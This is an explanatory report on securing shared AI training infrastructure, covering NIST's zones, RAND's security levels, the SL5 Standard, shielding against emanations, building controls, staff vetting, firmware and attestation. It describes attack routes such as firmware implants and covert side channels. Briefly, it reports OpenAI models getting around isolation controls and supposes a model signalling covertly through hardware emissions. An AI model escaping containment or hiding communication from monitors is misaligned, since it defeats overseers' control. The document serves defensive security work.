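# Security of Shared Computing Infrastructure and Tools for AI Training

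## What AI projects share and what must be protected

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks, and few projects own everything they need, so they share infrastructure. A university cluster serves dozens of research groups, a commercial cloud rents the same racks to competing firms, and many teams inside a frontier AI developer run their jobs on the same machines, software and storage. Shared infrastructure here means the facilities, machines, tools, storage and networks that more than one AI project uses. The operator is the organisation or team that runs it, and a tenant is a project, team or customer whose work runs on it.

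Sharing infrastructure spreads its cost across AI projects, but it also means that a stolen administrator's password, a tampered software library or a badly configured file system can expose every project at once, including those that made no mistake.

Scientific computing has faced this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, published a general description of supercomputers in *High-Performance Computing Security*, Special Publication (SP) 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). It notes that most such systems serve several projects and user communities, which makes them harder to secure than ordinary office computing. It divides a system into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*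 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft numbered SP 800-239, applies the same zones to AI data centres.

### One training job, from login to results

A researcher logs in to a machine in the access zone, which connects to outside networks. This zone verifies the identity of users and administrators, provides command-line sessions and web portals, and has dedicated data transfer nodes for moving large files. The researcher submits a training script and requests, for example, 512 accelerators, the chips (GPUs, TPUs and others) that do the arithmetic of training.

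The request goes to a scheduler in the management zone, which queues every tenant's requests and assigns machines as they come free. Slurm is the usual scheduler on supercomputer-style clusters, though Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing, is increasingly common. Administrators also use the management zone to configure the compute nodes, set up storage and networks, manage identities and collect logs, so an intruder who takes it over also controls much of the other three zones.

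In the computing zone, the assigned machines start containers, which are packages holding the researcher's code and the libraries it needs. Each container runs on top of drivers such as Nvidia's CUDA and includes frameworks such as PyTorch, often with another library for splitting a large model across many chips. The researcher wrote almost none of this software. The operator installs the operating system and basic software centrally and identically on all nodes, which is efficient but means that one bad image affects every node.

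The job then reads its training data from the data storage zone. Parallel file systems spread files over many servers and can deliver terabytes per second. AI data centres also rely on object stores, which keep raw text, images and video as separate items and offer only two operations, PUT and GET. Most parallel file systems have an old weakness in that they rely on the machine that mounts the storage, rather than the storage, to enforce permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system would have complete control of all the data on it and might also gain privileges in other zones.

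Now the accelerators begin to train. In the simplest arrangement each of N accelerators holds a full copy of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. Each works through its own slice of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which every weight should move. The accelerators then average their gradients,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and every copy makes the same update, w ← w − ηg, where η is a small step size. Engineers call the averaging an all-reduce. It recurs throughout the run, so the chips exchange data constantly, over links such as NVLink inside a rack and InfiniBand between racks. Many of these networks let one machine read or write another's memory directly, which saves time. The averaging also has a consequence for security: a wrong gradient from one machine enters every copy of the model. Division by N dilutes it, unless the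 wrong value is very large.

Hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and a single failed node can halt a run of several weeks. The job therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which it can resume. Each checkpoint is another complete copy of the model on storage that other tenants use.

After training, the model's weights either leave the data centre through a data transfer node or stay there and are used to answer users' requests through a gateway in the access zone. Some high-security data centres can cap the speed of traffic through the node and the gateway.

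### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

Supercomputers were developed for simulation. They solve equations for physicists and engineers, mostly on data that the users brought or produced themselves. Guo and Tomlinson list many differences in AI systems, zone by zone: denser and more varied accelerators, lower-precision arithmetic, stacked memory packaged next to the chip, networks tuned for sudden bursts of gradient traffic, and object storage as the main storage system.

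Much of this, such as the use of lower-precision numbers, concerns speed and changes little about who can break in. The differences that matter most for security are at the edges of the system. An AI data centre takes in large amounts of outside data and often serves a model to the public from the same site, so its access zone handles far more traffic from strangers than a supercomputer's login node does. There is also more to monitor in its management zone, because users are more varied, data and models move in and out, and regulators want records. Operators may also divide a single accelerator among several tenants to keep it busy. According to the paper, new AI data centres can be far larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers, which makes monitoring and anomaly detection harder.

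Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort, although its list of threats includes insiders and tampered components. They say that established standards and best practices for AI data centre security are lacking, and that their list of countermeasures is not comprehensive.

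NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. In late August, the agency's page for Guo and Tomlinson's document listed only that version, and no revised or final text appears to have followed by early October. The guidance is voluntary for private firms. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, says the final version may be incorporated into procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. It also notes that the draft describes responsibility as shared among operators, tenants and model owners but places most of it on operators. For now, SP 800-239 is best read as an overview, since it sets no requirement that an auditor could check.

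### The assets

Security engineers divide harm into three kinds. Loss of confidentiality means that someone reads or copies something they should not. Loss of integrity means that someone or something wrongly alters it. Loss of availability means that the rightful user cannot use it when needed. This section covers five kinds of asset on a shared cluster separately, because how serious each loss is depends on the asset.

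**Model weights.** Theft is the main risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, explains that the weights condense the computing, data and research that went into a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids this expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) notes in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. Loss of integrity would mean altered weights, for example a model with a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. Loss of availability means a stalled run or a lost checkpoint, which wastes time and money, but a project with good backups recovers.

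**Training data.** Confidentiality matters a lot for medical records or a client's files, but hardly at all for text scraped from the public web. Integrity matters for both, because an attacker who can add material to the data can change how the trained model behaves (data poisoning), and the change may show up long after the training run. The importance of availability depends mostly on how hard the data is to replace. Availability becomes urgent when a model trains on a live stream, as fraud detection systems do, because an attacker can then harm the model just by delaying the data.

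**Research methods** include architectures, training recipes and the code that implements them. They are much harder to keep secret than weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and moving that much data leaves traces, but a training trick may be a few lines of code or, in RAND's example, information that an engineer carries out in their head. More people also need to know the methods. The main integrity risk is subtle sabotage that makes experiments give slightly wrong results and misleads a team for months.

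**Credentials.** Passwords, keys and access tokens are valuable because of what they give access to. An intruder who uses a copied credential appears to be its owner. An intruder who can change permission records is more dangerous, because they can add their own account and keep access after the stolen password is changed. If credentials become unavailable, users cannot work and administrators cannot respond to the attack.

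For **computing time**, availability matters most. A flood of requests, an attack on the cooling system or another tenant's heavy use of the same network can each take away hours that a tenant has paid for. An intruder may also run their own jobs on someone else's allocation. A rival can learn what a tenant is working on from the size and timing of its jobs, though this leak is usually minor. Integrity means that the machine computes what it should, and it can fail without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory tests returns wrong results without raising an error.

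Other bodies draw up similar lists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* counts theft of weights and training data, sabotage or poisoning of training runs, and exploitation of hardware and firmware among the events with the gravest economic and national security consequences. ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification for AI computing platforms in 2026 that covers models, datasets, training and the running of trained models. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification calls for isolation between users of the same accelerator and the ability to resume training after an attack. ETSI also adds traceability to the usual three headings, through verifiable records of how developers built and trained a model. This is a sensible addition for shared machines,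 because without records an operator would have to assume after a break-in, to be safe, that the intruder had touched every user's runs.

### RAND's five security levels

Protection for AI is usually graded by the strongest attacker a system could be expected to stop. This scale comes from the 2024 RAND study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

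| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples | A measure that RAND first lists at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers trying every door at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
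| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top nations can run over 100 times a year | Limits on output speed, enforced in hardware |
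| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for their level, or most of them, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system can likely do so.

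RAND defines each level by the attackers it is meant to stop, and chose the measures for each level accordingly. It collected 38 routes by which someone might steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in, and experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it counters. The experts scored eight routes as likely infeasible for everyone below the state level. The resulting lists are estimates of the minimum, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

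This caution is justified because one neglected route to the weights can outweigh the protection of all the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that there are ten independent routes and that each gives an attacker a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose that the operator closes nine of them completely but forgets the tenth, a stray checkpoint in a scratch folder that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding. The overall risk is then 50%, higher than before. RAND also says that effort spent on one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

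The experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given such wide disagreement, the list of measures cannot guarantee the intended outcome.

RAND has since moved some way towards a checklist for the middle of the scale. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls (individual security requirements) adapted from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. They address 31 highly feasible routes of attack, and RAND expects an organisation to be able to put them in place in six to 12 months. The list makes it much easier to see which protections are missing, but SL3 is still defined by whether criminals and insiders would fail to steal the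 weights.

The scale in the 2024 study covers the theft of weights but not data poisoning, sabotage or lost computing time. This limit matters a lot on shared infrastructure, because a cluster could deserve a high rating and still train a model on poisoned data. The scale also doesn't determine which level a given project needs.

### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project inside a US non-profit that brings together security specialists and staff from AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The task force, which began in March 2025, aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

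Its first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) label it version 0.1, a preliminary draft, and expect to revise it heavily. They wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, so it lists what SL5 adds or changes and leaves most ordinary controls to existing baselines. This version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chip features and staff vetting. The listed contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to the document, being listed does not mean endorsement.

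Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. They want to protect more than RAND did. They include the weights of designated models, research and software that would help a rival catch up, and the models' inputs and outputs, and they aim to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose work a state might want to sabotage even if it has no need to steal it. They also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to them.

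Several of the hardest questions are still open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled adversary, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a determined state. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities together. The task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with developers, according to a team member's profile at MATS, a research training programme.

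### The levels developers have reached

Very little is public about which security levels AI developers have reached. The only estimate that has surfaced is from the talk of May 2025, in which Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought the most advanced had perhaps begun on parts of SL4 and that some developers were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that no company had stated it publicly. She works with these companies' security teams, so she has better information than most outsiders, but she also leads an effort whose case depends on present security falling short. She did not say which companies were at which level or show how she reached the estimate, which is now well over a year old.

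More recently, OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. This happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, on machines that OpenAI itself ran. The statement reports no theft of weights in that incident. The incident points to a weakness in containment, but it isn't enough to assign an SL number.

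## Buildings, building systems and the people who enter

Many software protections fail against someone who can touch the machine. A person at a rack can remove a drive or attach a device, and a person in the plant room can shut off the cooling for every tenant. The SL5 Standard covers buildings and staff, which Guo and Tomlinson left out, but it is designed for a far stronger attacker than most operators face.

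### From the fence to the rack

Thiergart and colleagues adapted their building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The SL5 version replaces classified information with a developer's protected models and secrets, and a government clearance with a company vetting level. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. That is probably quicker than waiting for a government official, but it means the approver works for the company that wants to open the building.

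The outer layers are a perimeter fence, checks at the building entrance and controlled areas inside. They make it more likely that guards will notice an intruder before the intruder reaches a Red Zone, the hardened area where staff and machines may handle protected information. Any system with a network path to that information must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no such path, and the two can share a building. Because network access determines the zone, an office in San Francisco where researchers use the protected network must meet the Red Zone rules, while a loading bay beside the cluster may not need to. These measures do not protect weights kept elsewhere, and Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

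The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the barrier must leave it intact. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where they verify their identity by more than one method and sensors detect whether anyone has followed them in.

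Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside. ICD 705 allows guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secret material is locked in approved containers, and five minutes if it is in the open. A running cluster can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply. An intruder could still pull out a drive in that time, which is a good reason to lock the racks too.

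The strictest rules apply to the Weight Enclave, the separately guarded part of the network that holds the model weights. Its cables must run through hardened, alarmed conduit wherever they leave the Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted, and its racks need their own radio shielding.

How much of ICD 705 a developer should adopt depends on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one subset for developers concerned about theft of weights and keys, and another for those also concerned about sabotage or theft of research methods. They also expect AI sites to need rules of their own. The NIST (2026) programme for a July workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 task force on such a set of rules, an overlay called AI705.

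### Leaks through radio, power lines and pipes

A changing electric current produces radio waves. Chips switch billions of times a second, so servers radiate constantly, in patterns that depend on the work they are doing. Their power draw also varies with the computation, and someone can detect this from outside by measuring the supply line. Governments use the codename TEMPEST for the study and prevention of such leaks.

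An eavesdropper can pick up what equipment emits by accident, but malicious code or hidden hardware that transmits on purpose can send data much faster. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from a non-profit AI research institute, lists speeds that researchers have achieved. One team used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete. Another used only software to vary a processor's power consumption and sent about 1,000 bits per second along the power line. Engineers have used purpose-built transducers to send 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel as sound. The water in cooling pipes can also carry sound and voltage. In all these cases the sender controlled something inside the building, so the figures overstate what passive listening would yield.

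Shielding surrounds equipment with conductive material that weakens the signal. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels:

reduction in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power inside / power outside).

Updated government rules call for at least 40 dB of RF shielding around a SCIF, according to DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a building contractor's leaflet. That much shielding lets through one ten-thousandth of the signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues ask for 100 dB around each rack that processes protected models, which lets through one ten-billionth.

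The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the practical effect. The most data that a channel can carry per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the signal's power and N the power of the background noise. Take a hypothetical transmitter with a band of 1 GHz whose signal, without shielding, reaches the listener exactly as strong as the noise. The table shows the theoretical minimum time to steal a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, and to steal a 256-bit encryption key.

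| Shielding | Maximum rate | Time to send the model | Time to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion bits/s | 9 minutes | Under a microsecond |
| 40 dB | About 144,000 bits/s | 45 days | 2 milliseconds |
| 100 dB | About 0.14 bits/s | Over 100,000 years | 30 minutes |

So shielding can make it infeasible to steal weights through radio emissions and still let an encryption key leak. The leaked key matters only if the thief can also get the encrypted copy of the weights that it unlocks.

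MIRI's proposal combines sheet-metal enclosures around groups of racks with jammers, sensors and surprise inspections, and it allows a leak of a few thousand bits per second. It is meant for inspectors checking that the owner of a data centre obeys an international agreement on AI, where an owner loses if caught cheating even once. It is less suited to stopping a spy, who could steal a key in a fraction of a second at that rate and may not mind being discovered afterwards.

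Every shield has openings, because power, water and air must get in. DAVIS Construction describes fitting metal pipes and ducts with non-conducting sections, so that they cannot carry radio signals through the wall, and connecting all the conductive parts to a common ground. Data cables are easier to secure because fibre-optic cables produce no electromagnetic emanations, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's government security manual (2025). Power cables need filters that pass the mains current and block higher-frequency signals. MIRI warns that even commercial TEMPEST-grade filters usually let through some frequencies in the kilohertz range, and suggests masking signals at those frequencies with noise.

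Thiergart and colleagues give another, more speculative reason for shielding individual racks. An advanced AI model might communicate secretly by varying its own hardware's emissions. A shield around the building would not block signals between racks inside it.

### Power and cooling controls

A building management system is the set of computers that runs a data centre's cooling, power distribution, fire suppression and door access. Operators now connect these systems to wider networks, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless News. The operator's facilities engineers and the firms that maintain the chillers, generators and batteries can typically log in from outside. In a rented building, the landlord's staff may also have accounts, and the tenant may have no say over any of them.

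An intruder with one of them could start by raising the temperature of the coolant. Accelerators slow down when they get too hot, and since the all-reduce cannot finish until the slowest chip has delivered its gradient, one hot rack slows the whole run. If the heat keeps rising, machines shut down and the run stops. The tenant then loses the work since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. With a checkpoint every T hours and a restart time of R hours, the average loss per stoppage is

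T/2 + R.

In a hypothetical run with hourly checkpoints and half-hour restarts, each stoppage would lose an average of half an hour of work plus the half hour needed to restart, so six stoppages a day would waste a quarter of the machine time. Hardware on large clusters fails so often that staff might mistake the first few stoppages for ordinary failures.

Tampering can also cause lasting damage. Stopping the coolant at full load, or switching the power rapidly on and off, could destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Overheating might cause silent data corruption, which would spoil the model without stopping the run.

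Spare equipment helps less against intruders than against ordinary breakdowns. TIA, a US telecommunications standards body, rates data centres from 1 to 4 by redundancy, and at Rating 4 a backup takes over with no human action. This works well for pumps that fail independently. If each of two such pumps has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both do is 0.01%. But if one control system runs both pumps, an intruder in that system can stop them together.

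The usual defences are a separate network for building controls, a one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in, maintenance accounts that work only during a visit, and temperature cut-offs that do not depend on software. They tend to fail when an exception bypasses them, such as a mobile modem that a contractor leaves attached to a chiller.

Tenable's *The shift from server racks to operational continuity in data center security* claims that a breach of building management systems is now as likely to cause a total outage as an attack on the network. Tenable sells security products for these systems, so its claim needs independent support. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, proposes that the US government bring AI data centres under a planned rule on reporting cyber incidents. Those reports could provide some of the data needed on such attacks.

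The SL5 Standard's physical protection controls cover escorts, vestibules and emissions, but none deals with tampering with power or cooling, even though Thiergart and colleagues count availability among their aims. The attack surface may be growing. The NIST workshop programme also lists a talk from the computer maker HPE on AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. Such an agent needs permission to change cooling settings, so anyone who can mislead it gains some control over them.

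### Vetting, escorts and two-person rules

An attacker may recruit someone who is allowed into the building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore give every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company checks their answers against sources it may lawfully use.

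| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; accepting dual authorisation |
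| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Government vetting also varies in depth with the job. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government summary, describes national security vetting for positions that could materially affect national security even when they involve no classified information.

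Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Keeping one pair on site around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A large cluster needs repairs every day and would need several pairs.

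A similar rule applies to commands. Under dual authorisation, two people must approve certain actions on protected models or their encryption keys, and for operations on weights at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If two of 100 custodians secretly work for an attacker and the system picks each pair at random, the chance that a given pair consists of both spies is 1 in 4,950. The protection is weaker if the attacker can influence the rota, or if the second person approves requests without reading them.

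Companies should also watch for warning signs. NIST cites evidence that people who commit some kinds of insider crime often show signs beforehand, such as continuing disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that security, legal and personnel staff share what they notice and suspend access when risk indicators appear. NIST adds that using personnel records to look for such signs can raise serious privacy concerns, so lawyers should take part.

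### RAND's secure inference data centre

Few people would need to enter a building designed for a single, unchanging task. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) presents a plan for such a site, which would only run trained models (inference) and is meant to meet SL5. In 2024 RAND said SL5 was not yet possible. Its researchers now think operators could build this narrower kind of facility today with proven technologies, but they also call for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim is still untested.

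The design relies on three techniques. Partitioning divides the system so that breaking into one part does not give access to the others. Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for example a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A question could enter through one diode and the answer leave through another, each under its own checks. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified for every possible input, which testing can rarely establish. RAND would use them for the most critical components and for the rules by which the separate parts exchange data. Such proofs do not catch errors in the specification or cover attacks that the designers left out of their model.

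Steve Comer of RAND and consultant William Young arrived at a very similar design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started with a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment without networking, restricts what may physically enter and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system brings only limited gains.

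Partitioning would work just as well for training. One-way links suit incoming training data, because a large pre-training run takes in far more data than it needs to send out, and no customer is waiting for an answer. Formal methods could cover small components at the boundary, such as the device that controls what data may leave, but it is hardly practical to prove much about the huge drivers and frameworks that training depends on.

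Fixed software and minimal staff are much harder to combine with training, because researchers change their code constantly and technicians have to replace failed parts. A developer could freeze the code for one large run and experiment elsewhere. The SL5 Standard similarly bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves but allows experiments outside them. Reinforcement learning would fit worst, because the model learns by acting in software environments that researchers keep revising. RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access rule out most other uses.

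### What existing standards leave out

Most operators follow more ordinary standards. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used ones, including NIST's general catalogue of controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, an auditing framework common among cloud companies. It found that these standards work well in the environments they were written for, but were not written with AI training in mind.

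The analysts found that physical attacks and attacks on power and cooling controls become more important when the attacker is a state. They also found that, outside classified sites, current data centre standards rarely require adequate protection against emanations, so an operator can pass its audits and still have no radio shielding. TIA's data centre standard covers building management and physical security, but it focuses mainly on keeping power, cooling and cabling running.

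The foundation considered only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. Shared buildings are probably less secure, since other tenants' staff and contractors work in the same building and one set of building control systems may serve all tenants. For now, the foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting what has to change for AI. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and recommends that the government designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure, with federal baselines for cybersecurity and physical security.

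### Objections to SCIF-style security

SCIF rules are expensive, and the 2025 update, which requires shielding to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, has made them more so. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expect that many, if not most, existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. They say accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports that most companies spent most of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical.

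The same selectiveness is the best answer to objections about cost. A developer can apply the strictest rules only to the racks that hold weights, and in a large cluster the chips cost far more than the metal around them. MIRI estimates that the parts for its retrofit would cost under 1% of the cluster's price, though the estimate is based on three weeks of research and leaves out guards and inspections. This answer is reasonable for a frontier developer planning a new site but poor for a university with a cluster in an old building, though few universities hold models that a state would go to such lengths to steal.

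Strict security can also drive staff away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research ideas from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive vetting, with major trade-offs for the organisation. Researchers who cannot travel freely, discuss their work or move to another employer may choose a different job, and losing the best of them harms the research the company wanted to protect. Companies can respond by placing the heaviest obligations on the few people who handle weights, as the SenL system does. This works less well for research methods, because a company cannot confine them to a few people. For other staff, RAND finds that meaningful improvements are possible at every level of protection, and that the two lowest levels mostly extend established practice.

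Private vetting is limited, however much a company spends on it. A US security clearance requires a federal sponsor and an official need for classified information, according to a RAND guide to personnel vetting. Model weights are not normally classified, so a company cannot have its staff cleared just because their work is sensitive. It can interview references and search court records, but it cannot ask an intelligence service whether a foreign government has approached an applicant.

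Thiergart and colleagues accept this and call private vetting "inherently limited". They see dual authorisation as partial compensation. It limits what one bad hire can do, but an attacker with a state's resources and years to prepare might recruit two employees. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. In September 2025 ClearanceJobs, a trade site, described an intelligence bill directing the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers, which falls far short of vetting their employees.

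## Chips, firmware and proof of what a machine is running

Guards and escorts protect a server only while it is in the building. They can't tell whether someone altered it before delivery, or whether an intruder has since changed its firmware over the network. Firmware is the software stored in the hardware components. It starts before the operating system and keeps running underneath it, so a tenant who sends a model to someone else's machine depends on firmware the tenant can't see.

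### Firmware and the management controller

A server contains several computers. The main processors run the operating system, but network cards, storage controllers and accelerators run their own firmware. The motherboard also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that the BMC works independently of the operating system and connects to the management zone over its own network. It can change startup settings, install firmware updates and control how the machine boots.

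Suppose an intruder takes over a BMC, for example through a leaked credential or an insecure remote interface, and uses its ordinary update function to write altered boot firmware (usually a type called UEFI) to a flash chip on the motherboard. At the next restart, this firmware runs first and tampers with the operating system as it loads. If an administrator reinstalls the operating system from a clean copy, the altered firmware infects that copy too, because reinstalling rewrites only the disk and not the flash chip. Replacing the disk would help only against a different kind of implant, one that hides in the disk's startup partition.

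Rewriting the flash chip should remove malicious firmware, but the baseboard management controller (BMC) often does the rewriting, and a compromised BMC could skip it and report success. The administrator may then have to attach a programming device to each chip by hand, which is very slow if thousands of servers are affected.

An intruder can sometimes attack a server's UEFI firmware without using the BMC. Some clouds rent out "bare metal", meaning a whole physical server with none of the operator's software between the customer and the hardware, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that this access makes UEFI attacks feasible. A malicious customer could leave an implant in the firmware to attack whoever rents the server next. Operators should therefore check and restore the firmware between customers, keep tenants off the BMC network and accept only signed updates.

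Accelerator firmware enforces the chip's own protections. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who can modify this firmware can disable memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Their standard requires accelerators to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if the person installing it fully controls the rest of the server.

SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports how the company Lava Labs ranks ten data centre risks. Firmware and hardware compromise comes first, insecure management controllers fourth and the supply chain fifth. The ranking is mainly by severity, so it does not mean that firmware attacks are common, and a stolen password is usually a much easier way in.

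### A protected start, step by step

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what a machine is running. It lets a developer training on a rented server release the key to their encrypted weights only if the server is in the expected state.

Proof of what a machine is running begins with a root of trust, a component whose code and keys nobody should be able to change after manufacture. A server may have a separate security chip for this, while an accelerator can have an identity key burned into fuses at the factory. A signature made with that key is evidence that the part is genuine, but the design could still have flaws, or someone could have tampered with the chip at the factory.

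Next comes measured boot. Before the root of trust runs the next piece of firmware, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. That piece of firmware does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A protected register m accumulates the hashes:

m ← H(m ‖ H(c)),

where c is the next component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values together. Software can add to m but can't set it to a value of its choice, so malicious code that loads late cannot erase the record of what came before. The final value shows which code the machine loaded and in what order. It does not show that the code is free of bugs, and it stays the same if an attacker exploits one of them an hour later.

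The developer's verification service then sends the server a random number. The root of trust signs a report containing this number, the measurements and a public key that the server has just created in protected memory. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. A valid signature proves that someone holding the chip's private key signed the report just now, but not that nobody has copied the key out of the chip or that the chip is in the right building.

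The service compares the measurements with a list of expected values. If six components each have three acceptable versions, there are 3⁶ = 729 valid values of m. The service can more easily check each component's hash against a list of 18 acceptable hashes, then recompute m to confirm that the log is complete. A match proves that the server loaded software on the list, but gives little assurance if the list includes a version with a known flaw or an update that someone tampered with before the vendor signed it.

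If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key from the report, so only the attested environment can open it. This step enforces the earlier checks without adding evidence of its own, since a server that fails them has only encrypted weights. The service cannot take the key back after releasing it.

Finally the server decrypts the weights and starts the job. The developer now has evidence about the firmware and operating system, and about the training container if the measurements include it. This evidence does not show that the training code does what its author intended or that the data is clean. A training run lasts for weeks, and every replacement for a failed machine must go through the same steps. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require continuous verification, with logs that reveal any tampering.

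### Confidential computing on accelerators

Attestation would be of limited use if an administrator could read the weights from memory once the job started. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data in hardware-protected memory, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the operator's software cannot read. On server processors, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which Intel supports with TDX and AMD with SEV-SNP.

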